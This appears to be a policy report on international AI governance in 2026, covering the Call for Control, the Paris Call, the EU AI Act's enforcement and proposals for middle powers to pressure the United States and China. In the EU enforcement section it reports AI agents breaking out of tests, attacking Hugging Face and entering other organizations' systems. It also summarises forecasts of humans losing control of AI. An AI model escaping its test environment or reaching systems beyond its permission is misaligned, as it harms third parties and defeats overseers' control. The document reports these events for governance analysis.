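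Under the 2026 text, governments should affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, keep clear chains of command, assess risks, test systems, train the people who use them, and share information about national oversight where security allows. A careful army would want to do most of this whatever its enemies did, since a weapon that malfunctions endangers its own troops. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the choice as a "prisoner's dilemma", but that description would fit a ban on autonomous weapons much better than a duty to test them.

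Including the great powers has not produced faster results. The United States, China and Russia all take part in the UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which work by consensus and have gone on for about a decade. Governments recently extended the talks to 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

### The Call for Control

After AI agents broke into real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, a group of governments turned to frontier models. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on 21 September, the day before the UN's week of speeches by national leaders. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three demands:

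1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before they deploy a model. Qualified independent evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
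3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain levels of capability.

The first signatories were leaders or foreign ministers from twenty states: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The president of the European Commission also signed. Some reports give the number of countries as 22, apparently because the list has 22 names, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland.

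The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign the Call. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* that the list of signatories had grown to 32 states and the Commission by late November. France was not among the first signatories, and it is unclear whether it is one of the twelve that signed later. A French declaration in November cites the Call as earlier work to build on, but that does not amount to signing it.

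The Call imposes no obligations. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no UN agency and does not specify the levels of capability that would bring states together. The first demand also has a gap. Companies can test their models, but only a government can make testing mandatory, and the American and Chinese governments have the most power over the leading companies. Although the Netherlands, for one, could withhold a great deal from developers that refuse, the signatories did not threaten to withhold anything.

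Some of this vagueness was deliberate. Stubb wants both powers to join eventually, according to the Greek site Infocom, which draws on his interview with Politico. He personally favors a new UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but he left its form open so as not to put off governments that distrust the UN. The organizers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, justified signing on the grounds that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

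### The Paris Call and the American companies

French President Emmanuel Macron tried to involve AI companies directly. On 9 November 2026 he held a meeting of about fifty people in Paris that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names six governments that signed at first: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

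The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Macron's two other priorities were sharing alerts about serious incidents and making developers take more responsibility. The companies also promised ways to shut down their systems. The declaration doesn't set shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, objected that it lacks effective means of enforcement.

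Even so, the Paris Call, unlike the September statement, includes a promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to give outside evaluators access to their models, which they can do without waiting for the American government to sign. But the promise is voluntary, so the companies can withdraw it, and Google and Meta have promised nothing under the Call.

Support among governments grew quickly. Two weeks after the meeting, Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers as supporters. Macron claimed the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He argued that developers should have to accept the principles to gain market access. If governments made this law, a company that refused would lose customers, much as chemical producers outside the Montreal Protocol lost trade.

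### What the two powers say they want

The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, two days after the Finnish and Norwegian statement. The Russian technology site CNews describes the American and Chinese positions as opposites. The American representative firmly rejected global governance of AI and said that states should not pass responsibility to international organizations. China called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the opposing view helped some major powers try to keep their technological lead through monopoly. In his speech at the UN, President Trump said that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and meant to stay there.

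The United States took the same position on the scientific panel in February. It objects to UN authority over AI in general, and better drafting would probably not change that. It is still willing to discuss risks with China directly.

China's conduct is harder to reconcile with its speeches. It signed the Paris summit statement in 2025, did not oppose the scientific panel and founded an organization of its own. But it was not among the first signatories of either text that calls for independent testing of frontier models. A government that wants limits on AI could have signed either without accepting any legal duty. Chinese officials may distrust statements drafted by Western governments, want limits mainly on American companies, or prefer to settle the matter with Washington. Their public statements don't show which reason applies.

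### Pressure on states that belong to both groups

Many countries want American chips as well as Chinese models, which are cheaper and often open-weight. Kazakhstan has gone furthest in trying to have both. Its AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later he went to Shanghai for the signing ceremony of China's organization. Kazakhstan also signed the Call for Control.

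The US State Department has since warned that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision of the technology, Business Standard reports. The warning names no country or organization, but Kazakhstan is an obvious target. It has a deal worth up to 10 billion dollars, involving Nvidia, to build a "data centre valley", and in 2025 it received a record 2.8 billion dollars in direct investment from China, by official count. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, called its position "very precarious". Because the warning is limited to countries "substantively engaging" in such initiatives, Kazakhstan may be able to keep its seat in the Chinese organization if it does little there.

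Norway has taken a safer route. It belongs to Pax Silica, helped to start the Call for Control and signed the Paris Call, but it was not among the named founders of China's organization. The American warning, read strictly, could still cover the Call, because Trump's government opposes the kind of international institution it proposes, but there is no sign that Washington has read the warning that way. Finland, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also belong to Pax Silica and were among the first to sign, so punishing signatories would mean punishing several Pax Silica members.

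China relies more on incentives. It has given official grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to figures from the AidData research lab cited by Business Standard. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two powers' approaches differ because the United States already has a strong network of allies, while China has to build a coalition. China's embassy in Washington says the two countries should not be "guarding against each other".

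The American warning is far milder than the sanctions on the International Criminal Court, but it could matter more for AI. A government that depends on Nvidia chips and American data centers has a good deal to lose by joining a regime the United States dislikes. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, point out that even Britain and Germany depend on decisions in Washington and Beijing for access to the most advanced systems. The countries with enough AI infrastructure to be useful members may therefore have the most to lose by joining.

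### Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked UN members to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He wants compatible national systems rather than one set of rules for the world. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the organizers did not aim for a treaty or binding rules.

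Poorer countries have few means to respond when an AI system causes harm. Gill said that high-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. The Bridgetown Call to Action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed that neighboring countries share pools of AI chips. Guterres has suggested a fund of about $3 billion to start, but the closing declaration named no donors.

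The organizers expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend. Neither government is known to have committed itself to anything. The lack of known commitments harms some proposals more than others. A response team in Barbados would be worth having even if both powers ignored the summit. Independent testing of the most advanced models would achieve little without the two governments' commitment, because the developers are in their countries.

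### The vote on Russia's draft

In the same week, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. The vote was 79 to 57. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing a UN press release. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

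Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored the draft along with Russia. It opposes a monopoly of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries and does not cover military uses, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. China voted in favor, as did Brazil, Egypt, India and Qatar, according to the Russian news site Nakanune. India and Qatar did so even though they belong to Pax Silica, the American group.

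The opponents gave different reasons. The United States said the draft favored particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural. Norway and Japan also voted against the draft. Mexico voted in favor but asked members to respect the mandates that the panel and the Dialogue already had.

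Only two countries voted against appointing the panel in February, but nine months later 57 voted against a text meant to support it, including European governments that had welcomed the panel's creation. Governments that like the panel evidently did not want Russia to redefine its work, and the sponsors' politics probably added to the opposition. The United States didn't cause most of the change. A UN body can lose broad support because of what its supporters try to do with it, as well as because a great power rejects it.

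Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused the Western states of using pretexts to put off important decisions. The complaint is weak when applied to this vote, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding and the draft contained no enforceable rules. It deserves more serious consideration as a criticism of voluntary agreements in general.

### Build now and let others join later?

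Supporters of going ahead without the two powers argue that institutions take years to build and that an absent state can later join only one that already exists. Earlier cases give this argument some support. The United States joined the International Labour Organization fifteen years after its founding, and it could return to the Paris Agreement within four months of leaving because the agreement was still in force.

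American policy on AI has moved similarly. Under Biden, the United States endorsed both military summits and signed the Council of Europe convention. Under Trump, it has stayed out of nearly everything it does not lead. A later president might reverse this, and would find it easier to rejoin working bodies than to start new ones. Horowitz and Kahn make a similar case for the military summits. They think the middle powers that created the process should keep it going without worrying about how far the United States and China take part. They also think it could take over some of the practical training that an American-led declaration used to provide. The argument that an absent power might return is weaker for China, whose policy does not change with elections.

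In the meantime, the members could also develop methods for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Once a good method exists, every government can use it. Sharing incident reports is harder because the serious incidents of 2026 happened at American companies. A reporting system that those companies ignored would collect mostly minor cases.

Critics of voluntary agreements worry that governments will sign them instead of passing laws. Mottley said in Bridgetown that "the horse has already bolted", and that only governments willing to regulate can rein in the concentration of power. None of the agreements since September sets a deadline for turning its promises into law. By contrast, Axworthy's invitation gave governments fourteen months to produce a landmine treaty. Guterres has asked for a framework within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December and can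 only recommend the task to his successor.

It is less clear which enforceable rules these agreements have delayed. No group of governments had a global treaty on frontier AI ready to sign. The agreements are more likely to have delayed measures that governments can take under their own laws. Mottley wants the ability to switch off any AI system Barbados buys to be a condition of purchase. She could require this without other governments' agreement, though a supplier might decide that so small a market isn't worth the effort. A supplier would find it much harder to give up the market of the European Union, which already has a law on frontier models.

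## EU law and AI developers based in the United States and China

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the strongest working example of AI rules that bind companies whose own governments never agreed to them. It applies to American and Chinese developers because they supply models in Europe, somewhat as the International Criminal Court can try a citizen of a non-member state for a crime committed in a member state. The Act has much less power over models that developers keep out of Europe. Foreign governments cannot veto it, but the United States can retaliate against the EU for enforcing it.

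### From a sale in Europe to a legal duty

The Act's rules on general-purpose models cover any model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The duties begin when a developer places such a model on the EU market, which means first supplying it there in the course of business, even for free. A developer can do this by selling access online, building the model into an app or publishing its parameters for download. The duties apply wherever the developer's offices and data centers are. A developer from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it to deal with the authorities.

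Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Free open-weight models are exempt from some of these requirements unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

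The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which may become important as training gets more efficient. DeepSeek-R1, for example, would not have qualified automatically.

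Article 55 also requires developers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks they pose. The risks include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's availability or order the developer to withdraw it from the EU market. Under procedural rules from July, evaluators can access a model through an API, the interface that outside programs use, according to Sorainen's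 *European Legal Update* (2026).

Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 50 billion could pay up to 1.5 billion. The higher ceiling that newspapers often cite, 35 million euros or 7 percent, applies to banned practices, such as making sexual images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

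The duties on model developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for the first year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins only in August 2027, according to Hill (2025), *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

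### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act states its duties in general terms. Independent experts, with input from nearly a thousand participants, turned them into a more detailed Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act still binds companies that refuse. Signatories can show that they obey the law by following the Code, and the Commission concentrates on checking that they follow it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that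 don't sign have to prove compliance another way.

The table uses the official list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), as it stood in September 2026.

| Position | US developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, Writer | None |
| Signed only safety and security | xAI | None |
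| Publicly refused | Meta | None known |
| Not on the list | Nvidia and others | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and others |

About 26 companies initially signed the Code (Kroet, 2025). It still has 21 full signatories, including all the large American companies. Meta said in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI objected mainly to the copyright rules.

The American signatures show that a company may accept foreign rules its own government dislikes. They are weaker evidence that the Code changed what these companies do. Its safety chapter partly describes existing practice, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already testing their models for dangerous abilities and publishing safety policies. No Chinese developer signed, which is a bigger weakness because China leads in open-weight models.

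### Questions but no penalties so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. He describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

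Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that about ten companies received the safety questions and about twenty received those on copyright and training data. The recipients included Chinese companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The office asked how developers secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. It also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work.

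Incidents that summer drew closer attention to OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organizations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports, citing Reuters, that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public.

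OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report incidents can't help much with those that a company has not noticed.

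In November, Virkkunen described investigations as something the Commission could still open, though some news reports call this an investigation. Hardwareluxx noted in October that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. Three months is too short to call this a failure. The Commission took about two years to move from formal proceedings to a fine in its first completed case against the social network X, under a different digital law. At that speed, it would rule on an AI model long after the developer had replaced the model.

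The incidents have also exposed a disagreement about the Act's scope. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so some lawyers conclude that it does not cover these incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

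The lawyers are probably right where a model was not yet on sale, because an escape is hard to describe as supplying a product. The exemption would help a company much less if it was testing a model it already sold in Europe. Article 55 also requires developers to deal with risks that arise from a model's development, so careless testing of a model that later reaches Europe may still count against them, though a court may have to decide.

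### Does the Brussels effect work for AI?

EU rules have often changed products outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies that want to sell in the EU adapt to its rules and apply them worldwide because running two versions costs more. Some later ask their own governments for similar laws so that domestic competitors face the same costs. Bradford's theory has five conditions: a large market, the capacity to regulate, a willingness to set strict rules, a target that cannot easily move away, and a product or process that companies cannot cheaply divide between markets.

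The EU easily meets the condition on market size, with about 450 million mostly prosperous consumers. A developer that sells subscriptions to businesses would lose a great deal by leaving, while a Chinese developer that gives its models away earns little in Europe and has less to lose. When the EU restricted chemicals, European manufacturers could supply much of what foreign ones withheld. Europe has no equal substitute for American and Chinese frontier AI, so its own companies would suffer if those developers left. Virkkunen wants Europe to develop its own models faster to reduce this dependence.

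Capacity is a more serious problem. In June 2026 the AI Office had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). It has since added 38 people, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it. The nonprofit Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter which complains that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and which asks the EU to develop the ability to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

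The EU has been willing to write strict rules but less consistent in applying them on time. The fourth condition holds for sales, because European customers stay in Europe even if a developer moves its headquarters. It does not hold for training, because a company can train models in any country with enough chips and electricity.

The most disputed condition is whether AI developers can comply with EU rules only in the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing arguments. Companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing data to comply with the EU's data protection law, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. The first argument is that AI differs because the expensive part is building the model, so a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation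 only to Europeans. The second is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and changing it for each market would cost so much that the Code becomes a worldwide minimum for signatories.

Each argument applies to some of the duties. A developer can't protect a model against theft only for Europe's benefit, since a copy stolen from a server in Texas works anywhere. A test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons gives the same result in every country, and a company that has paid for the test saves little by ignoring the result elsewhere. But a developer can limit documents and incident reports to the EU and apply stricter filters to European users. The Brussels effect is therefore likely to be strongest for security and testing, which are also the duties that matter most for worldwide risks. There is little direct evidence yet that the Act has improved either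 outside Europe.

### Selling another version, waiting or staying out

Companies have already withheld AI products from Europe. Meta's licenses for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 series, and later for Llama 4, gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU. OpenAI launched its video generator, Sora, in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU almost three months later. These cases show that a developer can release a model elsewhere first without making a separate European version. They involved several EU laws, especially on data protection, so they do not show how much the AI Act itself deters companies.

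Releasing a model later in Europe gives European regulators time, but it doesn't protect people in other countries, and it protects Europeans only from some dangers. A hacker in another region can use the model against a European hospital before any European has a subscription. If the developer publishes the parameters, people can copy the model into Europe even if the license forbids it. Under the Commission's guidelines, when a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market takes on the developer's duties. That company may know little about how the developer trained the model.

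Chinese open-weight developers are even harder to control. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company said that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the published models stayed available for download. The Commission could order DeepSeek to withdraw a model from the EU market, but nobody could recall every copy.

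A company can also keep its best model for internal use. The Act's preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so the scope of the exemption is open to dispute. A developer might use a powerful model to write its software or design its next models, and sell only a smaller one in Europe. The EU could then demand tests of the smaller model but would have no clear right to examine the more dangerous one.

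The Act also does little to regulate training. No developer needs the EU's permission to start a training run, and only those that plan to sell in Europe have to give notice when they cross the compute threshold and assess risks from development. The Act exempts AI used only for defense or national security, even by European governments, so the American and Chinese armed forces can use any model without considering it.

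These gaps matter little for local harms, such as those from unfair hiring software, but a great deal for a disaster that a single developer could cause while testing or using a model in its own country. The EU can make such a developer more careful if the developer values its European customers, but has no direct way to stop it.

### American pressure and European delay

The US government opposed the Code before it took effect. In April 2025 its mission to the EU sent the Commission objections to the draft, and when the first companies signed, the administration accused the Commission of forcing them to, Bertuzzi reported. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory toward American companies. After the EU fined X in December 2025, the United States barred five Europeans from entry,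 including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had promoted the EU's digital laws. The visa bans concerned rules on online content, but they were also a warning to officials who enforce other digital laws.

The American government argues that EU rules burden the most successful companies, which are mostly American, and that the fines work like a tariff. It also thinks heavy regulation will slow a technology in which it wants to stay ahead. The EU replies that any government may set conditions for selling in its own market, and that the same rules bind Mistral in Paris. The burden falls mainly on American companies because they build most of the largest models. The American complaint would be stronger if the Commission punished American companies for conduct it overlooked in European or Chinese developers, but it has so far punished nobody under these rules.

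American pressure could still affect enforcement without changing the law. Schwab and colleagues summarize Anton Leicht's argument that the EU's digital rules reached foreign companies only while few politicians paid attention to them. Any fine on an American AI developer would now become a trade dispute. European governments also rely on American chips, cloud services and military support. However, the Commission gained its powers over model developers on schedule and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks.

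The EU itself has delayed other parts of the Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, but proposed changes that November. The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

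Supporters of the delay said that companies could not comply before the technical standards and testing bodies were ready. Digital rights groups saw the wider package as a retreat under pressure from industry and the United States. Both explanations are plausible, since the standards were late and European companies also wanted relief. Lawfare notes that the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. But companies may have learned from it that they can get an EU deadline postponed if enough of them object.

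Politics may be shifting in the EU's favor. Uuk, summarizing a Financial Times report, writes that Brussels has failed to win Trump over to global rules but hopes for more from a Democratic-controlled Congress. Virkkunen argues that serious incidents will bring unwilling governments back to regulation. She has also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

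### Laws in other middle powers

No other middle power has put comparable duties on model developers. Schwab and colleagues examined rules and policies in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. They looked for provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting, and counted missing provisions as well as existing ones. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU required model developers to have their models evaluated.

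Most of the binding rules apply to companies that use AI or to people who misuse it. Prohibitions on how a system is used outnumber prohibitions on what it can do by nearly four to one, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act. Many countries also rely on existing regulators, whose powers come from older laws. This is practical, but it leaves decisions about dangerous abilities to the developer.

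The study, a working paper, counts provisions as of July 2026 but does not measure enforcement. Several countries may soon go further. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several members of the G7 group of rich democracies.

Among the other AI laws already in force, South Korea's AI Basic Act is the closest to the EU's. It took effect in January 2026, applies to foreign companies that affect the Korean market, and requires large ones to appoint a local representative. Developers have to assess and reduce risks from models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. But the government promised at least a year without fines, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars). Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties.

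## Proposals for other states to press the United States and China

The EU's AI Act cannot stop a company in California or Hangzhou from building a dangerous system at home. Only the United States and China can do that, so several authors have asked how middle powers might push them to. The most ambitious plan, from the AI safety organizations Conjecture and ControlAI, would have middle powers cut off trade with the United States and China step by step until both countries stop trying to build artificial superintelligence. Most think tanks instead recommend that middle powers share computing power, testing and purchasing so that they depend less on either country.

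### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

The plan is based on a forecast in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper from the same team. The paper assumes that access to the best AI will outweigh every other source of power, and that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow until the leader can overpower every other state. It expects such a race to end in one of three ways: one country wins; people lose control of the AI and either die out or permanently lose power; or a country that is falling behind attacks the leader and starts a major war.

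Middle powers do badly in all three outcomes the paper forecasts. They could back one superpower and hope it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". This would work only if the patron won the race, kept control of its AI, avoided a major war and then respected its ally's independence, which the ally could not enforce. If the forecast is right, preventing superintelligence is in middle powers' interest. The forecast is less certain for the case where progress stops before AI can automate AI research.

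The treaty would put three kinds of pressure on countries outside it:

1. *Trade limits.* Members would restrict exports of AI-related hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
2. *Rising penalties.* As a country's AI research became more dangerous, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut off all economic ties.
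3. *Force.* Members would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack, and claim a right to defend themselves against it.

Members would agree in advance which research triggers which penalty, and would impose the penalties together. The target would know what to avoid, and would have to spread any retaliation over the whole group. The target could end the pressure by accepting limits and inspections like those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

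The last step, a strike, is the hardest to defend. The UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and few lawyers would count AI research as one. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, so a strike could start the kind of war the plan is meant to prevent.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Until then, signing would place little burden on a government, because no member would have to impose penalties while the group was still weak. The European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia would easily meet the GDP threshold, with about 30 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates, but they have only about 9 percent of the world's population. Adding India would close that gap. Without India, the group would need something like Indonesia, Pakistan,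 Nigeria and Brazil together.

This entry-into-force threshold also uses the wrong criteria. The European Union and India could meet both by themselves, and the treaty would then take effect without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, which supply most of what makes a chip embargo possible. India is unlikely to be a founding member anyway, since it belongs to Pax Silica and was not among the first signatories of the Call for Control, which is much less demanding.

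The paper predicts that membership will then grow by itself, because each new member makes exclusion more damaging for those still outside. Eventually one superpower might join to weaken the other, which would then face isolation. China seems more likely to join first, since it has far less compute and says it wants limits on AI. But American allies would find it very hard to stay in a group that included China and punished the United States.

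The paper acknowledges that timing matters a great deal. Diplomacy and trade pressure might be enough if the treaty came early. A government that thought superintelligence was close might accept enormous temporary losses to get it, so even complete economic isolation might fail.

### Why Montreal's trade limits drew states in

The closest precedent is the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. Its members limited trade in CFCs with non-members, and later also limited trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Barrett credits these limits with much of the protocol's success. Each country that joined left non-members with fewer countries to trade these goods with, which gave them more reason to join.

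The effect can be written as a simple condition. Suppose a state gains *b* a year by staying out of a treaty, and would lose *v* a year if every other country refused to trade with it in the relevant goods. If members account for a share *m* of that trade, staying out costs it roughly *m* × *v*. It does better to join when

*m* > *b* / *v*.

If staying out is worth *b* = 10 to a state and its trade is worth *v* = 50, it should join once members hold more than a fifth of that trade. If *b* is 60 instead, it should stay out even if every other country has joined. Most countries were in the first position on CFCs, because substitutes were becoming available and the chemicals were a small part of any economy. A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting military supremacy is in the second position.

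The Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members was also believable because carrying it out helped the members. The restrictions kept CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty, and the members were giving up CFCs anyway, so they lost little by refusing to import them.

With AI, the sacrifice would be large, because members would have to stop buying services from the two countries that build nearly all the leading models. Other countries briefly lost access to two models in June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the order was lifted, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Governments that were alarmed by this brief loss would find it hard to threaten to give up access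 themselves.

The United States also pushed for the Montreal Protocol and its trade limits, and it stood to gain even if no other country cut its use of the chemicals. The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven states with two-thirds of world consumption ratified it, so the trade limits affected most of the market from the start. Because the United States has 72 percent of AI compute, other states could not meet a similar threshold without it. The protocol is therefore good evidence that trade limits can bring in reluctant smaller states, but almost no evidence that smaller states can use them to bring in the largest one.

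### Chip supply as a lever

The threat would be stronger if members withheld something both countries need and could not soon replace, most obviously advanced chips. When League of Nations members considered an oil embargo on Italy, American companies had plenty of oil to sell in their place. Nobody has similar spare capacity for the most advanced chips or the machines that make them.

| Supplier | Home | What it provides | When a cut-off would reduce the supply of AI chips |
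|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | Manufactures almost all leading AI chips | Within months, as chips in production and storage run out |
| SK Hynix and Samsung | South Korea | About 88 percent of the fast memory that AI chips need | Within months |
| Several Japanese firms | Japan | More than 90 percent of the light-sensitive chemicals, along with wafers and production equipment | Within months for the chemicals, which don't keep long |
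| ASML | Netherlands | The only machines that print the finest circuits | Perhaps a year or more for new machines, sooner if it also withheld parts and repairs |
| Zeiss | Germany | The mirrors and lenses inside ASML's machines | Later still, because ASML has to build the machines first |

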